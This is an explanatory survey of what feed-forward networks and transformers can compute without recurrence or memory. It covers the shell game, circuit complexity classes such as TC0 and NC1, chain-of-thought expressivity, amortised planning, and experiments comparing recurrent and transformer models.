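# What feed-forward networks can and cannot do without recurrence or memory

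## What a feed-forward network is and what it lacks

A feed-forward network is an artificial neural network whose connections form no loop. An input passes through a fixed number of layers to produce an output, and the network keeps nothing of the input afterwards. Many image classifiers work this way. So do the transformers behind today's language models, at least while they produce a single token (a word or a piece of one). A recurrent network has a loop that feeds some of its results back into itself, and it can keep doing this for as long as the input lasts. Neuroscientists and computer scientists have long argued over how much a system loses without a loop, and language models have brought the argument to a wider public.

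Cal Newport, a computer scientist who also writes for the New Yorker, argued in a March 2024 article, "Can an A.I. Make Plans?", and an accompanying blog post that language models will never truly plan, however large they grow, because their architectures are "static and feedforward, incapable of recurrence or iteration". His examples came from tests that Sébastien Bubeck's team at Microsoft Research ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The team gave the model the equation 7\*4 + 8\*8 = 92 and asked it to change one number on the left so that the total became 106. GPT-4 got it wrong, though changing the 4 to a 6 works. When the team asked for a poem whose last line reverses the first, the model began with "I heard his voice across the crowd" and so had to end with "Crowd the across voice his heard I". Newport's explanation was that both tasks require simulating the future.

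A reader replied under the post, agreeing that producing one token is feed-forward but pointing out that the model's output joins its input before the next token. The reader argued that this creates a loop, and that a user can tell a chatbot to write a plan and then carry it out. Newport was describing one run of the network, while the reader was describing many runs in a row, and much of the dispute about planning comes from switching between the two. Models that write out their reasoning before answering now solve far harder puzzles than these, but the architectural argument needs separate treatment.

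Calling a network "static" is a different criticism from calling it "feedforward". Newport returned to the first criticism in *When it Comes to AI* in late 2025, arguing that the same unchanging network produces every word, with no ongoing computation and no updatable model of its world. But an ordinary recurrent network is also unchanging once its training ends, so if something about the architecture rules out planning, it has to be the lack of recurrence.

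### Two formulas and three kinds of memory

Poole and Mackworth's textbook, in the section *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks*, writes a feed-forward network as functions nested inside one another. With three layers:

y = f3(f2(f1(x)))

Here x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each f is a layer, which multiplies the incoming numbers by weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets), adds up the products and puts each sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. A forward pass works out the formula once, from the inside to the outside. The textbook's example recognises handwritten digits with 784 pixel values, one intermediate layer of 512 units and ten outputs. It puts every image through the same two layers, however legible the digit is, and correctly labels 97.0% of images not used in training.

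The recurrent formula is

h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t))

where x(t) is the input at step t and h(t) is the state, meaning information that the system carries from one step to the next and updates. The function f and its weights stay the same throughout. After a thousand inputs f has run a thousand times, and each run had to wait for the one before. The length of the longest such chain of waiting is the serial depth of a computation. In a feed-forward network the designer sets it in advance; in a recurrent network it grows with the input.

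People use "memory" to mean three things: weights, context and state. The weights store what the network learned in training, such as the capital of France. The context is the input the network receives afresh on each pass, which for a language model is the user's text and everything the model has written so far. The state is the h(t) in the formula, and it is what people mean when they say that feed-forward networks have no memory. A language model with a long contract in its context has plenty of information about the past, but it has no running summary that it revises clause by clause.

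### The transformer's pass and its loop

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines the transformer formally. Each token becomes a vector that encodes both the token and its position, and the vectors pass through a fixed number of layers. Within a layer, an operation called attention first mixes information between positions. Each position scores the positions it can access, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of their contents. A small feed-forward block then transforms each position's vector separately. In models that generate text, a mask limits each position's attention to itself and earlier positions. The last position's vector in the top layer determines the next token.

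The system runs this pass in a loop. It appends the token that the pass produces to the text, runs the same network on the longer text, and repeats. When the appended tokens are intermediate reasoning, researchers call them a chain of thought. Formal results show that this loop lets a transformer solve problems that a single pass cannot.

Within one pass, information moves only upwards through the layers. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan et al., 2020) explains that a layer can use past results only from the layers below it. Suppose a model works out in layer 30, at the fifth word of a sentence, whom "she" refers to. Layer 10 cannot use that result at the sixth word or any later word, even though the result already exists. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) describes the only way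 down: the top layer's result selects a token, which enters at the bottom on the next pass. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most log2(100,000) bits, or about 17. The lower layers never receive the rest of what the top layer computed, except in newer designs that put a loop inside the model.

Attention needs a key vector and a value vector from every earlier token at every layer. Later positions score against the keys and average the values. These vectors come out the same each time the text goes through the network, so practical systems store them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains. The cache seems to contradict the idea that the network has no state, because it grows through a conversation and every new token draws on it, which looks very much like state.

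It holds nothing, however, that the text does not already fix. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) proves that the cache is a deterministic function of the tokens so far. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, checked the practical consequence on six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Each model generated 30 tokens with the cache, and then again with the cache deleted and everything recomputed from scratch, always choosing the most probable token. The outputs matched token for token. (Some layers attend only to a sliding window of recent text, and rebuilding their keys also takes each token's place in the window, which is bookkeeping.)

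*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) nevertheless calls the cache an exact internal state. This is correct in the systems theory sense, because the cache and the next token together determine what the model computes next. The disagreement is mostly verbal, but it exposes a gap in the argument from recomputation, because anyone who has the full list of inputs can recompute h(t) as well. The cache still differs from h(t) in how it changes and how it can be rebuilt. Later tokens leave earlier cache entries untouched, as the same paper proves, so the cache is a growing record, whereas a recurrent network overwrites h(t) at every step. A transformer can also rebuild the whole cache in one pass of fixed depth, however long the text is, while a classic recurrent network needs t sequential steps to rebuild h(t). If state means information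 that a system updates through an ever longer chain of steps, the ordinary transformer's only state is the text it has written.

### A ball under one of five cups

The shell game illustrates what a network can and cannot do without recurrence or memory. Researchers use versions of it as a test; *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026), for example, tests recurrent models on games with five identical cups and up to 16 swaps. An example game has five cups in places 1 to 5, with the ball under the cup in place 1, and eight swaps between places: 1↔2, 2↔4, 1↔3, 4↔5, 2↔5, 1↔3, 2↔3, 3↔4.

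A recurrent system needs to hold one number, the ball's place. If a swap involves that place, the system changes the number to the other place in the swap. Otherwise, the number stays the same. After each of the eight updates, the number is 2, 4, 4, 5, 2, 2, 3 and 4, so the ball ends in place 4.

A feed-forward network can find the ball after eight swaps in three rounds. Two successive swaps amount to a single rearrangement of all five cups, and the network can work out the combined effect of swaps 7 and 8 without knowing where the ball will be by then. A rearrangement can be written as five digits that give the new places of the cups from places 1 to 5, in order. Swaps 1 and 2 together make 41325, so the cup from place 1 ends up in place 4. The first round combines all four pairs of swaps at the same time, the second combines the four results in pairs, and the third combines the remaining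 two.

| Round | Rearrangements after the round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41325, 32154, 35142, 14235 |
| 2 | 53124, 25134 |
| 3 | 41253 |

The first digit of the last entry is 4, which agrees with the recurrent answer. The network needs three sequential steps instead of eight. Sixteen swaps take four steps, and a thousand take ten. But the network does more work overall, because each of its seven combinations follows all five cups, while the recurrent system followed only one.

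Transformers do learn this method in training. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models on rearrangement problems and examined their internal activity. The models combined adjacent stretches of the sequence layer by layer, and some first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step simulation.

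A network can also store a table of answers. Five cups allow ten different swaps, so there are 10^8 possible games of eight swaps, and with five starting places the table needs 500 million rows. Each additional swap multiplies the number of rows by ten. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu et al., 2022) considers a compromise in which each layer looks up a whole block of steps, but the width needed still grows exponentially with the length of the block. Pairwise combination avoids this growth because it uses the structure of the problem. How well such shortcuts work depends on the problem. With two cups, the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even. With five or more, theorems show (on a standard assumption) that no fixed number of layers is enough for games of every length.

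A transformer can also use its generation loop to keep track of the ball, by writing down the ball's place after each swap. One place out of five takes less than three bits, so it fits easily into a token. *Statler* (2023) tried this with GPT-3, an early language model, on text descriptions of a game with three cups. The model did better when it wrote the current state after every swap than when it was asked for the final position at once, and the advantage grew with the number of swaps.

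A video version of the game gives a similar-looking result that is harder to interpret. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) tested the leading video models of early 2026 on clips of three identical objects and five swaps. All of them scored at about the one in three expected from guessing, while a model they fine-tuned to write out the object's path before answering scored above 90%. Much of the trouble was in perception rather than in missing serial steps. Accuracy already fell sharply after a single swap, which a limit on depth cannot explain, and Gemini-3-Pro wrote out orderly lists of swaps that never happened in the video.

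### Unrolling the loop

The recurrent system's eight updates can also be arranged as eight layers, each of which takes in the result from the layer below and one new swap. This produces a feed-forward network that gives the same answers as the recurrent one. The method is called unrolling, and it works for any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps.

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, draw the strong conclusion that no task can be solved only with recurrence, because a recurrent network run for a finite number of steps can be unrolled into a feed-forward one. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, argue the other way from the same fact. They point out that a feed-forward network is a recurrent network whose loop connections all have weight zero, so the recurrent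 family is larger. A loop that can run in a brain or on a phone may also unroll into a network too deep for either.

The equivalence holds, but it assumes that the designer knows the number of steps in advance. If the game has a ninth swap, the eight-layer network has no layer to process it. The designer can add spare layers, but a long enough game will exceed those too. The recurrent system applies the same rule again for each extra swap. Pollett (2021) notes in *Recurrent Neural Networks* that a recurrent network learns one function for sequences of every length, which avoids training a separate model for each number of steps. Unless the designer forces the eight unrolled layers to share weights, each layer has to learn the swap rule separately.

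A recurrent network can also stop early. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe a recurrent image classifier, built by Spoerer and colleagues, that runs until its confidence passes a threshold, so it finishes sooner on easy images than on hard ones. With the same average amount of computation, it was about as accurate as ordinary feed-forward classifiers. But it could trade speed against accuracy within a single network, while the feed-forward approach needed a separate network for each amount of computation.

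### Recognition, deliberation and amortised planning

As a working definition, pattern recognition means using a fixed number of serial steps on every input, while deliberation means using more steps on harder inputs and being able to revise intermediate results. The digit classifier is a clear case of recognition. A conventional chess program clearly deliberates, because it searches before each move, generating possible future steps one after another and comparing where they lead. These definitions don't depend on how good the answers are, and a recogniser may well be right more often than a searcher.

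By this definition, a single pass of an ordinary transformer is recognition, however complex its computation. The generation loop can amount to deliberation, because a model can write more on a hard question than on an easy one and can revise its reasoning. Although it normally cannot delete a token, it can write that an earlier step was wrong and continue from there. It may not do so, even when its text is fluent.

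The wording of Newport's arithmetic puzzle doesn't determine what kind of computation solves it. A model that writes out its work can do a small search, trying 7\*5 for a total of 99 and then 7\*6 for 106. But subtraction also works, since 106 is 14 more than 92, which is two more sevens, so the 4 becomes a 6. This takes a short, fixed number of steps without simulating the future, and nothing in the feed-forward design forbids it. GPT-4's mistake is therefore weak evidence about what the architecture can do.

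The hardest case for the definition comes from training. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge distinguishes two ways of making a good choice. Given a situation x, direct optimisation searches for the action a that makes some score U(a, x) as high as possible, for instance by building a tree of moves on the spot. Amortised optimisation does the heavy computation beforehand. It collects many situations with good solutions, adjusts a network's weights until its outputs come close to those solutions, and then answers a new situation with one forward pass. The name comes from spreading the initial computation over many later uses.

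Amortised planning applies this to search by training a network to give immediately the answer that search would have found. The result is a policy, which means any mapping from what a system observes to what it outputs, however the system chooses. Chess networks trained this way play strongly without searching, because the planning was done when the training data was produced. The table of cup games is the extreme case, since filling it in meant following the ball through every possible game.

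The two methods may be impossible to tell apart from outside in familiar situations, but Millidge expects them to behave differently in new ones. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough computing time, and it can look further ahead if given more time. An amortised player would first have to see millions of games, and its play outside those games would depend on how well its network generalises. Even with unlimited computing power, it would converge on the best estimate of the solutions in its data, which may not be the best possible solutions. Many strong systems combine the two methods. The Go program AlphaGo uses a network's guesses to decide where to search and to judge positions without playing them out.

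A network trained only to imitate answers might still learn to search within its layers. Millidge thinks a powerful search is unlikely within a single pass, which has a fixed length and no support for branching, but more feasible across many passes, where the written tokens carry results forward. That seems right, but a single pass could still run a small search. Three possible moves with three replies each give nine outcomes, and a few layers could evaluate all nine in parallel and pick the best, because a search of known size can be unrolled into layers like any other loop. If all nine outcomes are bad, the pass has no layers left to widen the search.

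## What theorems prove about a fixed number of steps

A search of nine outcomes fits into a few layers, and since the 1960s theorists have tried to establish what else does. Their most famous result seems to settle the matter in favour of feed-forward networks. This is the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko proved in 1989 and which Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in another form the same year. It concerns networks with a single intermediate layer. Take any continuous function f on a bounded domain, such as all lists of n numbers between 0 and 1, and any margin of error ε, however small. Then there is a network g of this kind for which

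|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in the domain.

The theorem sets no limit on the number of units in the intermediate layer, and that number can be astronomical. A network that treats each small region of the domain separately, with ten regions along each of n dimensions, has to cover 10^n regions. The theorem allows solutions of this kind, such as the 500-million-row table of cup games. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that a network with a fixed number of layers is far more limited if its width may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. The theorem also guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. It applies only to a fixed n, so it does not cover inputs of unlimited length, such as a text or a game with any number of moves.

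### Parity and connectedness

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied what resources perceptrons need for different tasks. A perceptron computes some simple features of its input, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold θ. Suppose the features are just two inputs, each 0 or 1. No choice of weights and threshold makes the perceptron output 1 exactly when one input is 1 and the other is 0. Two zeros should give 0, so θ is at least 0. Either input alone should give 1, so each weight exceeds θ. Since θ isn't negative, the sum of the weights also exceeds θ, and the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

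XOR is the smallest case of parity, the question of whether the number of 1s is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute the parity of the black pixels in an image only if at least one of its features depends on every pixel. They also proved that if each feature can depend on only a fixed number of pixels, no perceptron can determine whether a black figure is connected (all in one piece) once the image is large enough.

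With one more layer, the network can compute parity. It uses n intermediate units for n inputs, and unit k outputs 1 if at least k of the inputs are 1. If m inputs are 1, the first m units output 1 and the rest output 0. The final unit adds these outputs with alternating signs, starting with +1, which gives 1 if m is odd and 0 if m is even. For 1,000 inputs this takes 1,000 intermediate units, while a table of every possible input would need 2^1000 rows.

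A network with enough layers can also compute connectedness, but in every known construction of polynomial size, the number of layers grows with the size of the input. It is still unknown whether a polynomial-size network could do it with a fixed number of layers, and much of the modern theory of transformers depends on questions like this.

### Four classes of problem

Complexity theorists study such questions with circuits, which are loop-free networks of logic gates. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and a majority gate when more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its single input. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, so it measures serial depth. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists consider a family of circuits, one for each input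 length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. In the first three classes below, size may grow only polynomially.

| Class | What it allows | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Fixed depth; AND, OR and NOT gates, with any number of inputs to a gate | Adding two binary numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Multiplying two binary numbers |
| NC1 | Depth proportional to log n; AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs | Evaluating a logical formula such as "(p and q) or not r" |
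| P | Any method that takes a polynomial number of steps on an ordinary computer | Working out the output of a circuit of any depth from its wiring and inputs |

Each class contains the ones above it. Theorists have proved that TC0 is larger than AC0 by showing that no AC0 circuits compute majority or parity for every n. Nobody has proved that NC1, or even P, is larger than TC0.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* equates TC0 with the problems that plain feed-forward networks can solve at fixed depth and polynomial width. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) uses the fact that a few ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero, can act as a threshold gate in a TC0 circuit. If s is the number of inputs that are 1, then relu(s − k + 1) − relu(s − k) equals 1 when s is at least k and 0 otherwise.

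### Why a single pass fits inside TC0

A circuit of fixed depth can imitate a transformer's whole forward pass, provided that the transformer has a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. This holds even though attention, which compares every position with every other, makes a transformer look more powerful than a plain network. The usual assumption is that for a text of n tokens, each number has about log n bits, or some fixed multiple of this. For a million tokens, log n is about 20, which is just enough bits to number the positions and count them.

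Short numbers make most of the work easy. A function of c·log n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so a circuit can contain the function's entire table at polynomial size and fixed depth. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the general method, which is to build a small circuit for each part of a layer and then join them up. For a transformer whose vectors have a fixed number of entries, it goes as follows:

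1. Each position looks up the vector for its token and its place in the text. This is a table.
2. Each position computes its query, key and value vectors, and every pair of positions computes a score. Each score takes a fixed number of multiplications and additions on short numbers, and the circuit works out all n² scores at the same time.
3. To turn the scores into weights, the circuit looks up the exponential of each score in a table and then adds up to n of the results. This sum is where majority gates become necessary. With them, a circuit can test simultaneously whether at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to n of a row of bits are 1, and so count the bits at fixed depth. A more elaborate version of the same idea adds n whole numbers.
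4. The circuit divides each exponential by the total, multiplies it by the value vector at that position, and adds again.
5. The feed-forward block takes another fixed amount of arithmetic at each position.

If a circuit of depth c can compute one layer, then a circuit of depth c·L can compute L layers, whatever the length of the text. The whole pass is therefore in TC0. This holds for every setting of the weights, so training cannot change it, but it applies only to a single pass, not to the generation loop.

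TC0 is still a broad class that includes multiplication, division and sorting. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that transformers can solve every problem in TC0 if their vectors may grow polynomially with the input length n and each input length may have its own model.

The result depends on the precision. Li and colleagues also considered transformers that use a fixed number of bits and round after every addition, as real hardware does. These fall into AC0 and so cannot compute parity on long inputs, because rounding can stop a running total from growing. With three significant digits, for example, a total of 1,000 stays at 1,000 however many times 1 is added. They left open whether the TC0 bound survives rounding after every addition for floating-point numbers whose length grows with log n. Unlimited precision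 would make transformers much more powerful, but few theorists consider it realistic.

### Five cups and paths through a graph

The cup game is the standard example of a problem that theorists believe is outside TC0. David Barrington proved in 1986 that composing a long series of rearrangements of five objects is NC1-complete, which means that the problem is in NC1 and that an AC0 circuit can translate any other NC1 problem into such a series. If a fixed number of layers could follow five cups through games of every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

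Barrington's proof turns logic gates into moves of the cups. Let A be the rearrangement 23451 (again written as the cups' new places), and let B be 31524. To compute "p and q", make up to four moves:

- A, if p is true
- B, if q is true
- the reverse of A, if p is true
- the reverse of B, if q is true

If p is false, only B and its reverse can remain, and they cancel. If q is false, only A and its reverse can remain, and they cancel too. If both are true, the four moves together produce 35214, in which every cup has changed places. A ball under any cup therefore moves if "p and q" is true and stays put otherwise.

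Once the places are renumbered, this result can serve as A or B in a larger formula, and a NOT gate takes one extra rearrangement. Each level of gates multiplies the number of moves by four, so a formula with log2 n levels becomes a game of 4^(log2 n) = n² moves, which is polynomial in n. The method fails with four cups because the four moves always cancel out by the third level of nesting.

Graph connectivity is the other main example, and it generalises Minsky and Papert's question about figures. Given a set of points and a list of the connections between them, the task is to decide whether a path leads from one particular point to another. Drawing a conclusion from a long chain of "if A then B" statements has the same form. The task is difficult because each connection to follow depends on where the previous one led. When the connections are one-way, the problem is complete for the class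 NL, which contains NC1, so a fixed-depth solution would have even more surprising consequences than one for the cups.

### The assumption behind these results

The argument about cups fails if TC0 equals NC1, and the one about one-way connectivity fails if TC0 equals NL. Hardly anyone expects either equality to hold, but nobody has ruled them out. In January 2026, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* called the separation of fixed-depth from log-depth circuits a fundamental open problem. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* noted that theorists lack strong lower bounds even for threshold circuits of depth three. Kolaitis and Sengupta's August survey also listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question.

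AI systems proved several major results in complexity theory in November 2026. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic independently proved that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. That theorem concerns the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute certain polynomials. It does not imply that P differs from NP, nor does it separate TC0 from NC1.

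The other result, an intermediate step in a long OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication, is closer to the subject. It proves that checking a list of n items for duplicates takes at least n(log n)^a gates, for some positive constant a. Earlier lower bounds for comparable problems on general circuits were only linear in n, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. Separating NC1 from TC0 would take a problem in NC1 that no fixed-depth circuits of polynomial size can solve, but such circuits can find duplicates by comparing all pairs of items at the same time. Whether the two classes differ therefore appears to be still open in early December 2026.

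The gap in the theory also makes it hard to prove unconditional limits on plain feed-forward networks. Since ReLU units can imitate threshold gates, proving that polynomial-size ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers cannot solve a particular yes-or-no problem would also prove that the problem lies outside TC0.

### A lower bound without the assumption

In text-generating transformers, a mask hides later text from each position. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) used this weakness in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* to prove the first unconditional lower bound for such transformers with more than one layer.

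The task resembles a bus journey with several changes. Each leg has its own table, which lists the stop that each line reaches from each starting stop. The list of lines to take comes after all the tables. To find the destination, the model has to look up the legs in order, using the result of each look-up for the next. It cannot combine legs in advance while processing the tables, because the list of lines is not yet available at those positions. Each layer therefore gives the last position only about one more useful look-up.

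Chen and colleagues proved that an L-layer model fails at a version of this task with L legs if

H·d·p ≤ n^(1/16^L),

where H is the number of attention heads, d the size of each head and p the number of bits per number. One extra layer is enough to solve the task with a much smaller model. So is writing down the intermediate stops, which allows even a one-layer model to succeed. An encoder, which is a transformer without the mask, needs only about log L layers, because every position can see the list of lines and the model can combine legs in pairs.

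The proof settles the question in principle, but it applies only to texts far longer than any used in practice. If H·d·p is 1,000, which is less than in any modern language model, the text must have at least 1,000^16 = 10^48 tokens for one layer and 10^768 for two. Comparable lower bounds for encoders would be harder to prove, since Chen and colleagues show that they would require a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

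### How far a given depth reaches

Theorems about fixed depth are about inputs that grow without limit, but real inputs are finite. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) therefore calculates how many layers a transformer needs to solve graph connectivity and recognise regular languages on inputs of a given length. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of possible states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. Following a ball under five cups is such a problem, with five states.

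For any regular language, they proved that 4⌈log2 n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for strings of n symbols, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The method is the same pairwise combination used for the cups, so doubling the length adds only four layers. They also constructed a looped version that runs a block of eight layers ⌈log2 n⌉ times, followed by nine more layers. It uses the same weights for every input length.

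Graph connectivity takes 2⌈log2 n⌉ + 18 layers for a graph with n points. The network first records which pairs of points are directly connected. It then finds a path of at most two connections from i to j if some point k is directly connected to both (or is one of them and is directly connected to the other). The next round joins these paths into paths of at most four connections, the round after that into paths of at most eight, and so on. After ⌈log2 n⌉ rounds, the network has covered every path.

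| Layers | Regular languages: length of string | Connectivity: points in graph |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 107 | 128 |
| 80 | about 440,000 | about 2.1 billion |

The paper's introduction gives these figures, but those for strings are slightly too high because they allow fractional rounds. With whole rounds, 32 layers cover strings of 64 symbols and 80 layers cover 262,144. For a graph of n points, the construction adds n³ blank tokens to the input so that the network has enough positions to check all intermediate points at the same time. That is about two million tokens for 128 points and about 10^28 for 2.1 billion. Some of the construction's attention heads must also attend to later positions, which text-generating models do not allow.

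A transformer with 85 layers can follow five cups through a million moves, and four more layers would double that number, even if no fixed depth is enough for cup games of every length. For this kind of problem, the limit of a fixed-depth model may therefore lie beyond any input it will receive. These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but whether training finds them has to be tested by experiment.

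Extra width is a poor substitute for extra depth. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays in TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the input. Even transformers with logarithmic depth cannot solve the hardest problems in P, called P-complete problems, unless every problem in P has a fast parallel solution, which few theorists believe. One P-complete problem is evaluating a circuit of any depth. In a deep circuit, gates depend on the outputs of earlier gates, and nobody knows a general way to combine those steps in advance.

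### What written steps add

The theorems above concern a single pass. When a transformer runs in a loop and reads its own output, what it can compute depends on how many tokens it may write before answering.

Letting a transformer write a few intermediate tokens before it answers does not help much. With about log n such tokens for an input of length n, a transformer of fixed depth and log precision can still solve only problems in TC0. Li and colleagues explain that if each token is one of two symbols, log2 n tokens can form only n different chains. A circuit can examine all the chains at the same time, check which one the transformer would have written, and output the resulting answer.

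*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer can recognise every regular language with a number of tokens proportional to n. It can write down the state after each symbol, just as it can write down the ball's place after each swap. With a polynomial number of tokens, it can solve exactly the problems in P.

In the proof for P, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. Each token the transformer writes records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved in one step. The transformer has no tape, so it must reconstruct the symbol under the machine's head. It adds up the earlier moves to find the head's position, looks for the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote then.

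Li and colleagues use circuits instead. Their transformer writes one gate's output per token, so T tokens are enough to evaluate a circuit of T gates, however deep it is. Each written output enters the next pass at the bottom layer, so that pass can use every layer to build on it.

These are idealised models. Merrill and Sabharwal assume a simplified form of attention and a slightly modified way of normalising vectors. They also acknowledge that a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical with a large model. For example, with a prompt of 10,000 tokens, n³ steps would be a trillion.

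The tokens also need to form one long chain. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares one chain of polynomial length with a majority vote over polynomially many chains of fixed length. The task is to tell which of two points is connected to a third. The long chain can solve it, but the vote does hardly better than chance, assuming TC0 does not contain all problems solvable with logarithmic memory. Each short chain is in TC0, and counting the votes adds only a majority gate, so the whole vote is in TC0 too.

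In a simplified model, each written step reveals the neighbours of one point in a graph made of two separate paths, each of length L. L − 1 steps are enough to find the answer, but with (L − 2)/2 steps or fewer, the chance of being right is exactly one half.

Running a network repeatedly does not guarantee more serial depth, either. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start from noise and run the same network repeatedly to remove it. Liu and colleagues proved that if the network is in TC0 and the output has a fixed size, the procedure can solve only problems in TC0, even with infinitely many steps. This is because the process converges so quickly that a fixed number of steps comes close enough to the final result. The theorem assumes that the network has learned to denoise well, so the limit may not apply to a network trained for another purpose.

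These results concern what a transformer could do with suitable weights. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent, the standard training method, learns to solve problems like the cup game correctly by writing out each state. For rearrangements of several objects, however, the model is reliable only up to a fixed multiple of the training length. If it then trains on its own longer solutions, each round doubles the length it can handle.

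### Planning

Planning is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. In each state, a decision-maker picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Planning means finding a policy with the highest expected total reward. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that this problem is P-complete when the input lists all the states, actions and probabilities. A feed-forward network therefore probably cannot solve it in a single pass, even if the network's depth grows logarithmically with the size of the input. They also proved that fast parallel methods exist when every action has only one possible outcome, as in finding a route on a map, so looking ahead does not in itself require many serial steps.

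Amortised planning, which does the heavy computation during training, does not always avoid the difficulty. Liu and colleagues constructed decision processes in which even an approximately optimal policy is "inherently serial", meaning that polynomial-size circuits can compute it only if their depth grows faster than every fixed power of log n. The result assumes that some problems in P are inherently serial. A policy could be this demanding if, for example, each state displayed a large circuit with its inputs and the reward depended on naming the correct output. Training could teach a network the task, but it could not work out the answer for every circuit in advance.

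This limit on amortised planning is real but narrow, because it concerns the worst case in processes that theorists designed to be hard. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most practical instances of a serial problem may have parallel solutions, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. They also hypothesise that mathematical question answering and simulating many interacting bodies are inherently serial. The theorem does not apply to ordinary chess because the board has a fixed size.

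### Recurrent networks and Turing machines

In the early 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network of fixed size can imitate any Turing machine, and so compute anything that a computer can. The proof depends on numbers of unlimited precision, so it doesn't show that recurrence alone gives a network this power, although people often cite it for that.

The network stores the machine's tape in the digits of its units' values. A unit holds a number s between 0 and 1 that encodes a stack of bits. To put a bit b on top of the stack, the network replaces s with s/4 + (2b + 1)/4. Starting from s = 0, adding a 1 gives 0.75, and then adding a 0 gives 0.4375. The top bit is 1 if s is at least one half. To remove it, the network computes 4s − (2b + 1), which turns 0.4375 back into 0.75. Two such stacks make a tape, one for the part to the left of the machine's head and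 one for the part to the right.

Each bit on the stack takes up two binary digits of s, so a 32-bit s can hold only 16 stack bits. A network of m units with p bits each has at most 2^(m·p) states, so with fixed precision it is a finite-state machine and can recognise only regular languages. It can track five cups through any number of swaps, which no transformer can do in a single pass if TC0 differs from NC1. But it cannot check whether brackets match when the nesting may be arbitrarily deep, because it eventually runs out of states to count them.

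A transformer that can write any number of tokens can also simulate any Turing machine, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that logarithmic precision is enough. The model can recover the tape from the text it has written, so it doesn't have to store the whole tape in a single number. Its numbers need only enough bits to identify a position in that text.

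## Experiments that train networks with and without recurrence

Training starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them to reduce errors on a set of examples. It can miss a solution that theorems show exists, or find one that works only on inputs resembling the examples. Researchers have therefore trained feed-forward and recurrent networks on the same tasks. Fair comparisons are difficult because a recurrent layer reuses its weights at every step, so it usually does more computation than a feed-forward layer with the same number of weights.

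### How many layers the cup game takes in practice

In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) trained several kinds of network to follow all five cups through a sequence of rearrangements. They used the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, which are enough to make the problem NC1-complete. At each position, the network had to give the combined effect of the rearrangements so far, in a single pass and without writing out intermediate steps. For each sequence length, they looked for the smallest number of layers that reached 90% accuracy on new sequences.

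An ordinary recurrent network needed only one layer at every length tested, while the transformer needed more layers as the sequences grew. The theorems predict this difference. But the transformer also needed more layers for longer sequences on a comparison task with 60 other operations. The order of these operations matters, but a fixed-depth circuit can handle the task at any length. The experiment doesn't show whether transformers cannot express that circuit's solution or whether they can but training fails to find it.

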